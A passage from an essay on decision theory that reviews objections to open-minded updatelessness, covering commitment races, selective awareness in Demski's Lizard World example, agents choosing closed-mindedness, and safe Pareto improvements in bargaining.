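Kokotajlo doubted that this solved his problem. In the discussion under the essay by Macé and colleagues, he described agents that deliberately act in unexpected ways. Others notice and revise their priors to include this behavior, and under the revised priors, giving in looks like the best policy from the start. Agents would then race to shape one another's awareness. He wrote, "It's literally the commitment races problem". He suspected that a revised prior might be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, but wanted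 to see how much of the problem this removed.

The reply was that open-mindedness gives others a reason to make you aware only of things you would have wanted to know about at the start. Alice would have wanted to know about crazy predictors, so this answers the objection in her case. But an opponent can also choose what to leave out. In Demski's example of Lizard World, somebody who wanted the agent to refuse Omega could tell it about the lizards and never mention the anti-lizards. The agent would have wanted to know about both, and may do worse after hearing about only one than if it had heard about neither.

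Another participant objected that Alice doesn't need a new theory. She knows that her model is imperfect, so she can reserve some probability for the possibility that all her specific hypotheses are wrong, and then calculate whether to commit. The reply was that such a reserve is sensible and might prevent some bad commitments, but it doesn't tell her what to do when she later thinks of a specific possibility that she had not considered. She must still choose between the judgment of her less aware self and the judgment she would have made if she had been aware of every possibility.

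A crazy predictor could still be rational. It might have unusual preferences or have committed itself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. This makes the example more relevant to the war over bargaining solutions, where an open-minded B could learn of A's standard, decide what probability it should have assigned to such opponents, and perhaps give up its commitment to punish them.

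### What the proposal leaves open

An open-minded agent has less reason to fear further thought, because it doesn't have to keep a policy it adopted before an important possibility occurred to it. But open-mindedness can't undo what the agent has already done. If Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, she can no longer swerve. Macé and colleagues also set aside the question of how to extend the idea to uncertainty about mathematics, and their model takes a theory of how to set priors as an input. When Kokotajlo questioned whether an agent could reconstruct a prior over mathematical facts, the reply was that every theory that needs such a prior has this problem.

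An open-minded agent may also decide to become closed-minded, in which case it fails the test of reflective consistency. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons. Open-mindedness may take more computation. The agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Or other agents may treat a closed-minded agent differently, for example by taking its commitments more seriously because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. The last reason brings back the incentive to commit early.

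Soto thought that open-minded updatelessness left the basic trade-off in place and was mainly a way to find partial commitments that look good by our current understanding of game theory. A reader more favorable to the proposal argued that the theory can recommend closing the agent's mind if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, such as other agents that would punish it. Without such a reason, the reader thought, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness is harmful. This defends the theory as advice to a single agent, but two agents that follow the advice can still reach different conclusions about each other.

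A complete theory of awareness would not have helped the two players who each said 0.8, because both had already thought of Hawk and Dove and knew the payoffs. To avoid the crash, at least one of them needed a different probability, or a policy that allowed for its own probability being wrong. Soto and others at or near the Center on Long-Term Risk have therefore looked for safeguards that work whatever the agents believe about each other. One candidate is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. For example, A and B might agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will settle the matter in a way that is better for both than a war. The Center published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.
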